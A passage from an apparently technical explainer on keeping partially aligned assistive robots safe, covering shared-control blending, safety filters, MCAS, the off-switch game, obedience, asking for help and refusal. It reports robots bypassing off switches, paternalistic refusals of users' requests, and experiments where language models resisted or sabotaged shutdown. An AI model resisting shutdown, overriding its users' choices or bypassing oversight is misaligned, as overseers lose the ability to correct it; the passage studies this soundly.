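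The participants were mostly young people from a university campus, and the robot identified objects by markers attached to them. The study measured success, time and satisfaction, but not collisions. Even a correct goal does not specify the route. If the goal is "bring the mug" and a laptop is in the way, the person still has to steer around the laptop, which is possible only if the robot's share of control is small enough.

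### Two safe commands, one collision

Suppose a vase stands between the arm and the person. The person steers to pass 0.3 m to the left of its centre, and the robot plans to pass 0.3 m to the right. Either route is safe. An equal blend passes at

$$0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0,$$

which is straight into the vase. If the vase has a radius of 10 cm and the mug a radius of 5 cm, they collide whenever the mug's centre passes within 15 cm of the vase's. That happens for every $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 0.75. A system that raises $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 as it grows more confident has to cross this range, and may do so just as the arm reaches the vase.

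Giving the robot a small share of the blend reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the blended route passes 24 cm to the left of the vase, which is safe. But if the person had chosen to pass at 16 cm, with 1 cm to spare, the blended route would be 11 cm to the left and would hit the vase.

A weighted average of two commands lies on the straight line between them. If the set of safe commands is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, then a blend of safe commands is also safe. An obstacle makes a hole in the set, so a blend of two safe commands can fall inside the hole and be unsafe.

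Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that the underlying mistake is to reduce each party to a single plan before combining them. The robot might have judged the left-hand route almost as good as the right-hand one, but it submits only its favourite. Trautman would keep all the routes and choose the one that does best on safety, efficiency and agreement with the person together. In simplified form, route $f_k$ scores

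$$w_k \exp\left(-\frac{(h - f_k)^2}{2v_k}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the robot's own rating of the route, $h$ is the person's route, and $v_k$ reflects how much room there is for compromise. Suppose the robot rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4, and $v_k$ is 0.04 m² for both. The right-hand route is 0.6 m from the person's, so its score falls to 0.007. The left-hand route keeps its 0.4, and the arm goes left with the person.

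Trautman proves that ordinary blending gives the best answer when each party has only one plausible plan, and that in general it does not when either has several. The proof holds for any measure of agreement, but it does not show how often blending causes a collision. The paper reports no experiments, and the alternative it proposes requires a good model of what the person might do next.

### Checking safety after combining

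A simpler reply is to keep the blend and put a safety check after it. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, do this at the stage that converts a target for the gripper into joint angles, which engineers call *inverse kinematics*. The person and the robot each propose a position and angle for the gripper, and the program blends them. The robot's share shrinks as the two positions move apart, so it would be small in the vase example. BarrierIK then looks for joint angles that come as close as possible to the blended target while meeting a barrier condition:

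$$\nabla h_o(\theta)^\top \Delta\theta + K(h_o(\theta)) \ge 0$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of joint angles, $\Delta\theta$ is the next change in them, and $h_o$ is the distance between the arm and obstacle $o$, minus a safety margin. $K$ sets how fast the arm may approach the obstacle. The distance is measured from the whole arm, so the check also applies when the elbow swings towards the vase while the mug goes safely round it.

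Guler and colleagues first tested the method without a person, in 40 simulated runs in each of two scenes. In one, the gripper passed through the openings of a shelf along a path designed to clip the frame. In the other, three cylinders moved slowly around the gripper. The table compares BarrierIK with a controller that ignores obstacles and one that penalizes being near them. Joint jerk measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes.

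| Scene | Controller | Collisions per run | Joint jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | Ignores obstacles | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| Shelf | Penalty | 19.3 | 57.2 |
| Shelf | BarrierIK | 16.8 | 65.9 |
| Moving cylinders | Ignores obstacles | 13.4 | 45.6 |
| Moving cylinders | Penalty | 1.6 | 33.6 |
| Moving cylinders | BarrierIK | 2.1 | 54.5 |

BarrierIK did not prevent all collisions, and among the moving cylinders it had slightly more than the penalty, though Guler and colleagues report that its contacts were shorter and shallower. They attribute the remaining collisions to the program's separate position steps and to a solver that meets the condition only approximately. The program also ignores how fast obstacles are moving. The condition is therefore a hard constraint in the formulation, but the implementation lacks the guarantee of an exact filter. The extra jerk could also cause a spill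 if the arm is holding a full mug.

Ten people then used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated arm put three cubes in a basket, with and without the robot's help. Help led to more collisions with all three control methods. Participants had the fewest collisions when they used BarrierIK without help. When they had help, they had fewer collisions with BarrierIK than without it. The safety check seems to have contributed more to safety than the help did, though the study was too small to settle this. On average, participants rated BarrierIK with help highest and steering without help or obstacle avoidance second, but the differences were not statistically significant.

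A check after the blend leaves two problems. It can stop the arm from hitting the vase but doesn't choose which side to pass on, so an evenly blended command may leave the arm hovering in front of the vase. It can also overrule a person who knows something the robot doesn't. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, imagines an operator steering a robot through a crowd towards a service elevator. The operator has heard that the elevator the crowd is waiting for is coming, and so knows that the crowd is about to clear. A guard that rejects unsafe commands sends the robot along the wall instead, where the departing crowd traps it. Trautman's method would keep the route through the crowd as an unlikely option and choose it because the operator did. This is only a thought experiment, and the guard's route would have been the better one if the crowd's elevator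 had been late.

### Shared control with a proven bound

A different approach is to calculate in advance how likely the combined behaviour is to end in a crash. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, model both parties as choosing actions with certain probabilities, and blend the probabilities instead of the motions:

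$$\sigma(s,a) = b(s)\,\sigma_H(s,a) + (1-b(s))\,\sigma_R(s,a)$$

$\sigma_H(s,a)$ is the probability that the person chooses action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma_R(s,a)$ is the same probability for the robot, and $b(s)$ is the person's share of control. At the vase, an equal blend would go left or right with equal probability and never choose the middle. If the controller drew a new direction at every step, the arm could still zigzag into the vase. The calculation covers the whole run, so it accounts for this.

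A small example shows how the bound on risk limits the person's share of control. A system makes two choices in a row, each between a riskier and a safer action. The riskier action leads towards harm 60% of the time and the safer one 40%, and harm follows only if both steps go badly. A person who chooses at random comes to harm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To keep the risk below 0.21, the blend of the person's and robot's choices must select the safer action about 71% of the time. If the person has half the control, the robot must choose the safer action 92% of the time. If the person has 60%, the blend selects the safer action only 70% of the time even when the robot always chooses it, so no protocol can meet the limit. The largest share the person can keep is 58.2%.

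Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, look for the blend of the person's and the robot's commands that meets a safety requirement while changing the person's behaviour as little as possible. They measure the change by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any action in any state. Their algorithm tries a limit on this difference and checks whether any blend within it meets the requirement. It lowers the limit if one does and raises it if none does, halving the range of possible limits each time. Seven rounds find the smallest possible change to within 0.01.

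Both papers test this on a simulated wheelchair in a room with a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at random. Five people steered the wheelchair across the room, and a program estimated each person's $\sigma_H$ from their commands. The probability of reaching the exit without a crash had to be at least 0.7. With one participant's own steering, it was 0.546. In the 2016 version, it would have been 0.906 with the robot alone, and the blend reached 0.747 by changing the participant's choices by up to 0.27. The 2019 method met the same requirement with a change of no more than 0.03.

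A required success probability of 0.7 still allows the wheelchair to fail three times in ten, which would be too often for a task involving a mug of hot tea. Stricter requirements take more control away from the person. In a simulated drone mission with a tight time limit, raising the required probability from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the largest change from 0.38 to 0.60.

The proof also depends on $\sigma_H$ matching the person's commands. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that estimating a person's probability of success to within 0.05, with 99% confidence, takes 1,060 demonstrations. They also assume that the person does not adapt to the help. Someone who notices that the wheelchair avoids the vacuum cleaner may stop looking out for it. Their commands then no longer match $\sigma_H$, and the bound does not apply.

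### A filter that overrides the driver

Fu and colleagues' robot has a share of only 0.1, so it can hardly resist the person. A safety filter on the person's commands instead lets the machine override them. Oh and colleagues trained such a filter for racing. It applies a barrier condition to the driver's commands and lets the safety value fall by at most 30% in one step.

In practice, the filter tests 2,000 weighted averages of the driver's command and the emergency fallback's command, and uses the permitted one closest to the driver's. Because it tests the averages themselves, it can reject one that would hit something. Oh and colleagues tried searching all possible actions, but this was less safe because the learned safety values contain errors.

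They tested the filter with 83 drivers, most with little racing experience, in a realistic racing simulator. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under one of three conditions, then five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 drivers had the smooth filter, 29 had a last-resort switch, and 25 had no filter. The drivers knew only that they might receive help. Arrows on the screen showed when a filter changed the steering or braking, and by how much.

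Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the difference in collisions with the other car was not significant. One likely reason is that the filter did not account for a hostile opponent, because doing so would prevent all overtaking. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

Drivers with the smooth filter reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the switch. The smooth filter intervened more often (30.3% of driving time, compared with 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller (0.184, compared with 0.305). Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but not significantly higher than drivers with the smooth filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise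 agency or comfort, but with fewer than 30 drivers in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss.

Both groups with a filter drove slower laps after it was removed, while the unassisted group kept improving. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with the worry that people come to rely on the filter.

The drivers' goal also matched the filter's, because nobody was trying to leave the track. The study therefore provides little evidence about a case like the elevator, where the person has a good reason for a command that the filter rejects. The filter also took its readings directly from the simulator, so it was never tested with a faulty sensor.

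### MCAS: an override acting on a wrong reading

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

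On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down although the aircraft was not climbing too steeply. The captain repeatedly countered it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. Pulling the column back did not stop MCAS, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the system. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

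The pilots had a way to stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But a cut-off switch doesn't help much if pilots don't know which system is counteracting their commands. The arrows in the racing simulator were meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

Although MCAS was not a formal safety filter, such a filter could fail in the same way because its guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the state. Smoother corrections would not have helped. If the racing filter had placed the edge of the track five metres too close, it would have gently steered the car away from usable track.

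The US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to MCAS before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. The new version compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the column.

Not all of these changes would suit the tea arm. It could compare two cameras before overriding the user, but if only one shows a hand in the way, the comparison doesn't reveal which is wrong. An aircraft can fly on without MCAS, but the arm has no equally safe response. If it ignores the reading, it may hit a real hand, and stopping with a hot mug can be dangerous too.

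## When a robot should obey, ask or refuse

A robot that doubts a command can obey it, override it, announce what it plans to do and wait, ask what the person meant, or refuse and explain why. Researchers have used game theory and statistics to work out when each response serves the person best. Their results depend on the robot's objective being roughly right, or at least on the robot allowing for the chance that its objective is wrong.

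### The off-switch game

Suppose the tea arm is about to carry the mug across the table. It estimates that this is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes three options for a robot in this position. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either let it continue or switch it off.

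Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to that person is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.8\,(1-e)\times 10 - 0.2\,e \times 20 = 8 - 12e.$$

The value of deferring falls below 4 once $e$ exceeds one third, and is only 2 at $e = 0.5$, where the person's choice carries no information. A robot that treated being switched off as a random failure would therefore have no reason to leave the off switch working.

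In general, let $U$ be the value of the action to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows it. The robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person is perfectly rational. It is positive if the robot also gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot gains from waiting because a rational person presses the switch only when the action would do harm.

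The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
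| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

A partially aligned robot may belong in the bottom row. If the arm's specified objective has no term for laptops and the arm treats that objective as certain, it will be sure that crossing the keyboard is fine, and by its own estimate waiting can only make the outcome worse. Milder overconfidence also does harm. Suppose the arm puts the probability at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.80, and the person errs 10% of the time. The arm values acting at 9.7 and deferring at 8.9, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 6.8.

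A robot with no idea what the person wants cannot choose a useful action to propose, so making the robot doubt everything is not a solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

A single error rate is also a simplification, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore models the person as noisily rational, allowing the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 10$, the person wrongly stops a good crossing 27% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth 5.4. With $\beta = 20$, these rates rise to 38% and 27%,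 and deferring is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting.

Some people should not have control of the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, who should not have an off button. They add that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A tremor may cause the user of an assistive arm to press the wrong button, but the button should then be improved rather than removed.

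The game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns from the person's stated preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They too find that the robot leaves its switch enabled only if it remains uncertain about what the person values. A robot that has learned from years of a user's choices may therefore have less reason to wait for an answer. Acting without one is reasonable if the robot learned the right thing, but dangerous if the decision involves a laptop and none of those earlier choices did.

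### When the robot and the person know different things

The person in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants a software assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

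| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide from the version alone. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person stops the assistant on version 1.0 and lets it continue on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code immediately and waits only when it has newer code. Older code then yields 1 on average and newer code 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the person's objective and the person reasons perfectly.

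Always waiting is still optimal when the person knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to wait when it knows everything the person knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a version of the game with three operating systems, the assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is to run one type of code without asking, which is worth 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for always waiting.

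This is partly because waiting can convey information. If the assistant waits only when it has newer code, a person who knows this can tell whether it has newer code. But similar results hold even when the person ignores this clue, because new information also makes better combinations of acting and waiting possible.

If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring becomes optimal again. Adding only a few possible messages does not have this effect, and in some games adding one changes the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. The tea arm should therefore report what it knows before it asks. If its wrist sensor detects a loose lid, it should say "The lid is loose. May I cross the table?" rather than just "May I cross the table?" In practice, the person can take in only a sentence or two, so the arm still has to choose what to report.

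These results also assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the person and the robot maximise the same payoff. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that this payoff may not include everything the person cares about. If it leaves something out, a robot arm that stops asking in order to raise the payoff could make the person worse off.

### Orders from people who make mistakes

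*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a long series of orders instead of one decision. At each step in its supervision model, the person orders an action and the robot chooses whether to follow the order or do something else. The reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is again a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, with weights $\theta$ that only the person knows. The person is noisily rational, and the robot learns about the weights from the orders. For most of the analysis, the robot's choice at one step does not affect the situation at the next.

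A blindly obedient robot always follows the order. The alternative is a robot that estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the difference in expected reward the *autonomy advantage*:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n, a_n) - R(s_n, o_n)\right]$$

Here $o_n$ is the order at step $n$ and $a_n$ is the robot's action. They prove that if the robot uses the average of $\theta$ over all the values it considers possible, weighted by probability, the advantage is never negative. This is because following the order is always one of the robot's options, so it departs from the order only when it expects another action to do better. Such a robot matches the obedient one at every step only if the person always gives the best order.

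Suppose a person has sent a robot arm round a laptop nine times and on the tenth, while talking on the phone, tells it to go straight across. An obedient arm crosses the keyboard, but an arm that has learned from the earlier orders goes round. The more mistakes a person makes, the larger the learning robot's advantage eventually becomes, though the robot also takes longer to learn from such a person. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are actually best.

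All this assumes that the robot's features include everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a person who cared about ten features. When they removed features from the robot's model, the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. The robot also became less obedient than it would have been with a complete model. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did not stop it from eventually reaching its full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

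For example, suppose the arm judges routes by length alone and can choose one of 60, 80 or 100 cm. The 60 cm route crosses the laptop, and the person orders the 80 cm route, which goes round it. No weight on length makes the 80 cm route better than both of the others, because an arm that prefers short routes will choose 60 cm and one that prefers long routes will choose 100 cm. The arm will therefore treat the order as a mistake.

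An order that no weights can explain is also a sign that a feature is missing. Milli and colleagues test for this with a robot that chooses the *maximum-likelihood* weights, those that make the orders given so far most probable. On the first order, this robot is at least as obedient as any other robot that estimates $\theta$. It obeys whenever some set of weights would make the order the best choice, provided the weights are allowed to be large enough.

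During a *burn-in* period of $B$ orders, the robot obeys every time. After each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the action it would choose using those weights matches the one ordered. If its list of features is complete, the two should nearly always match. If the share of matches is below a threshold close to 1, the robot keeps obeying after the burn-in. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. In simulations with a burn-in of ten orders, the test improved the results when features were missing and did not reduce the robot's eventual performance when none were.

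The test works less well when the robot has few options. If the arm can choose only between the 60 cm and 80 cm routes, an order to take the longer one is consistent with a preference for long routes. The arm passes the test and wrongly infers that the person has this preference. It will then take the longer route needlessly when the table is empty, and it may cross a laptop when one lies on that route.

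Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err towards obedience. This advice suits orders that mainly affect the person giving them. It is less suitable when an order endangers someone else, and a safety filter should still block the motion in that case.

### Asking for help with a guarantee

When an instruction is ambiguous, asking is often better than risking a mistake, but a robot that asks about everything is of little use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, the statistical method that set the alarm distance for the stop button.

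A language model first reads the instruction and a description of the scene. It proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability $\hat f(x)_y$ to each option $y$ in situation $x$. These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them:

1. Collect $N$ example situations of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
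2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let $\hat q$ be the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.
5. If one listed option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

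With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, $\hat q$ is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. The person says "bring the mug" when there are two mugs on the table, and the model gives the blue one a probability of 0.52 and the white one 0.36. Both remain, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the blue mug had a probability of 0.90, the robot would fetch it without asking.

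The correct option in a new situation is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores. The chance that it ranks 341st or lower, and so stays on the list, is at least 341/401, or 85%. This holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because the robot asks more questions when the model is worse. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain answer letters, the robot still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

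The guaranteed 85% is an average over all the sets of examples someone might have collected. A household has only one set, so Ren and colleagues calibrate slightly more strictly, which gives a 99% chance that the guarantee holds for the set actually used. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the robot's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

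In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92%. In another, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan.

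The guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly, the scene description is accurate, and new situations resemble the examples. It also counts all failures equally, however serious. One kitchen instruction was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A robot that chose the metal bowl once in ten times and made no other mistakes would meet the 85% target.

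A partially aligned robot's list of options also limits its questions, because it asks only about differences that appear in the list. If it asks "The blue mug or the white one?", the answer settles which mug the person wants, but both options may involve carrying the mug over a laptop.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. The robot samples ten possible motions and predicts the outcome of each with a learned world model. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and chooses one of the descriptions or "none of the above". Calibration then narrows the options. If one motion remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct the motion, and learns from the correction.

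When this robot put a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The rate was 10% when people decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several trained copies of its policy disagreed. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. In the tea example, the method could reject the route over the laptop only if the description mentioned the laptop and the model recognised the problem.

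In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models that output movements directly. A small added network estimates how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks an expert to supply the movement when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run whole tasks with many candidate values and count the failures for each. They accept a value only if a count that low would be unlikely if the true failure rate were at the permitted maximum.

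Each threshold must meet a stricter standard when more are tested. With 100 trial runs, a permitted failure rate of 10% and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a threshold, a single candidate threshold passes with up to four failures. With ten candidates, each may fail at most twice. Of those that pass, the program picks the one that asks for help least often. On four sets of benchmark tasks, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of model without help, and met the target in most settings. But it needs an expert who can take over at any step, which the user of an assistive arm may be unable to do.

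A guarantee can also apply only to the cases that matter most. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) studies a program that rewords instructions for a robot, though rewording sometimes lowers the robot's success rate. The program is calibrated only on examples where this happened, which ensures that it wrongly permits rewording in at most a chosen share of such cases. The same approach could limit how often a robot proceeds without asking when an action is dangerous, but someone would first have to collect and label enough examples of dangerous actions.

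### Refusing like a guide dog

A robot sometimes knows enough to refuse a command. A guide dog that hears "go" while a car is approaching stays where it is. Trainers and researchers call this *intelligent disobedience*. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a comparison of guide dogs with a four-legged robot, describes it as a critical safety skill for when the dog perceives a hazard its handler doesn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop.

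Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the choice between obeying and refusing as a game in which a person proposes actions and a robot obeys or disobeys. If the robot disobeys, nothing changes. The person can tell which actions reach the goal but not which of the others are harmful, while the robot can tell both. The robot gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action or obeying a harmful one. Its best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and obey all others. If a safe path to the goal exists, the two then reach the goal in a finite number of steps.

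The robot does not have to know the goal or gain anything from reaching it. This is useful for a partially aligned robot. For example, a robot arm can recognise that a toddler's hand is in the way without knowing why the person wants the tea.

Refusing can also leave the person and the robot stuck. Hornig and Mirsky define a *safety trap* as a set of states from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. If the only route to the person runs past the toddler, the person keeps asking for the tea, the arm keeps refusing, and the tea never arrives. Under the paper's scoring, the arm does better this way than by finishing the task, because it gains a point for each refusal. A designer could remove that incentive by giving no points for correct refusals while keeping the penalties for both kinds of mistake. The arm would still need a way out of the trap, such as asking an adult to move the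 child.

The model assumes that the surroundings do not change and that the robot correctly identifies harm. In practice, a toddler may walk away, so an order that was dangerous a moment ago may now be safe. If a faulty sensor detects a hand that isn't there, the arm refuses a safe order.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects other reasons a robot might refuse. It may lack the ingredients for a sandwich, it may be a taxi that could be damaged if it drives off-road as its passenger wants, or it may be a home robot that won't bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a similar case in a care home, where a resident named Mohammed asks a robot to fetch a bag. The robot starts from fixed objectives, such as keeping the resident safe. It infers that Mohammed wants to relax, and then that the bag probably contains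 cigarettes. It finds that the request conflicts with its fixed objectives, overrides the request and tries to resolve the conflict.

When a guide dog refuses to cross in front of a car, it serves its blind handler's own objective, because a handler who knew about the car would not want to cross. This is a poor model for refusing beer to the alcoholic or cigarettes to Mohammed, who probably know the risks already. A robot that refuses them replaces their judgement about what matters with its designer's. There may be good reasons to refuse, such as a care plan the resident has agreed to or oxygen equipment in the room, but better sensors alone do not justify it.

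The robot can tell these cases apart in practice by explaining its refusal and seeing whether the person still wants the action. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* requires a chain of command through which the user can override the robot's objection. If the arm says "There is an open laptop under this route" and the person answers "It's broken, go ahead", the arm should go ahead. When the risk falls on somebody else, the person's insistence is not enough to override the refusal. The parent can accept the risk to their own laptop but not to their daughter's laptop, and nobody at the table should be able to authorise the arm to hit the toddler.

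### Why the stop should not depend on the robot's reasoning

The robot's software decides whether to ask, refuse or defer, and it bases that decision on the objective that may be wrong. If a stop button only sends that software a message, "stop" is one more order that the robot may misunderstand, classify as a mistake or fail to process. The arm in the bottom row of the off-switch table would calculate no benefit from complying. A physical stop should therefore act on the motors and brakes through a separate circuit that the planning software cannot delay or change.

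Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade experiment that did not involve a robot. Models solving maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. The figure rose to 84% when it was told in advance to comply, and to 100% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else, even if it was also told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under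 the clearer instructions.

Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish what they took to be their main task, and that the experiment was weak evidence of a drive to survive. One commenter countered that the models may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, but give explicit instructions more weight for now. The commenter argued that this explains the results better than ambiguous instructions do.

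AI systems have not always followed clear instructions to allow shutdown. In the robot-dog experiment, such instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, and that the instruction's wording and position greatly affected how often models interfered.

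A robot arm that keeps moving because its instructions were ambiguous can scald someone as badly as one that keeps moving to protect itself, and household instructions are nearly always ambiguous. A separate stop circuit can stop the arm in both cases.

An independent stop also works when someone presses it by mistake. If a toddler hits the button, the tea is delayed, which is usually acceptable if the stop always works. But stopping must itself be safe. If cutting the power lets the arm sag, a full mug could tip into the person's lap, so the brakes must hold the arm in place without power. The person must also be able to reach and press the button, so someone with little strength in their hands may need a switch they can press with their head or foot.

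## What proofs, simulations and trials can show

To find out whether the tea arm is safe, engineers can prove properties of a mathematical model of it, run its software in a simulation, or watch the real arm carry mugs. The table shows how far each method lets them answer the three questions about a partially aligned robot.

| | Does the robot keep its constraints? | Do the constraints cover the harms people care about? | Can people correct what is left? |
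|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes, wherever the model is accurate | No | Only the machine's side, such as its stopping distance |
| Simulation | Partly, because simulators have errors | It can reveal a gap if the scene contains the hazard | Only if the simulated person behaves like a real one |
| Physical trials | They limit how often it breaks them in the tested conditions | They can also reveal hazards that nobody thought of simulating | Yes, if real users take part |

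### Proofs about a model

A proof covers every state in its model, including states that tests would almost never reach. If a filter is provably safe whenever its assumptions hold, the arm can hit a hand only when an assumption fails:

$$P(\text{contact}) \le P(\text{an assumption fails})$$

This gives engineers something easier to measure than collisions. Suppose the proof allows for a camera error of up to 5 cm. Engineers can compare the camera with a more accurate tracking system on every delivery and count how often the error exceeds that. If it does in one delivery in 1,000, and a hand comes near the arm's path in one in 100, both happen in one delivery in 100,000, provided the two are unrelated. But a hand reaching for the mug may block the camera's view and so cause the error. If every large error came with a hand in the way, both would happen in one delivery in 1,000.

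Proofs about the learned task policy itself are much rarer. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) notes that strong guarantees for deep networks exist only for restricted problems and simple designs.

### Simulators and world models

In a physics simulator, engineers program the shapes, weights and friction of objects, and the robot's software controls a simulated body. They can run thousands of tests at little expense and without risk of injuring anyone. But liquids and soft objects are hard to simulate, so a movement that keeps tea in a simulated mug might spill it from a real one.

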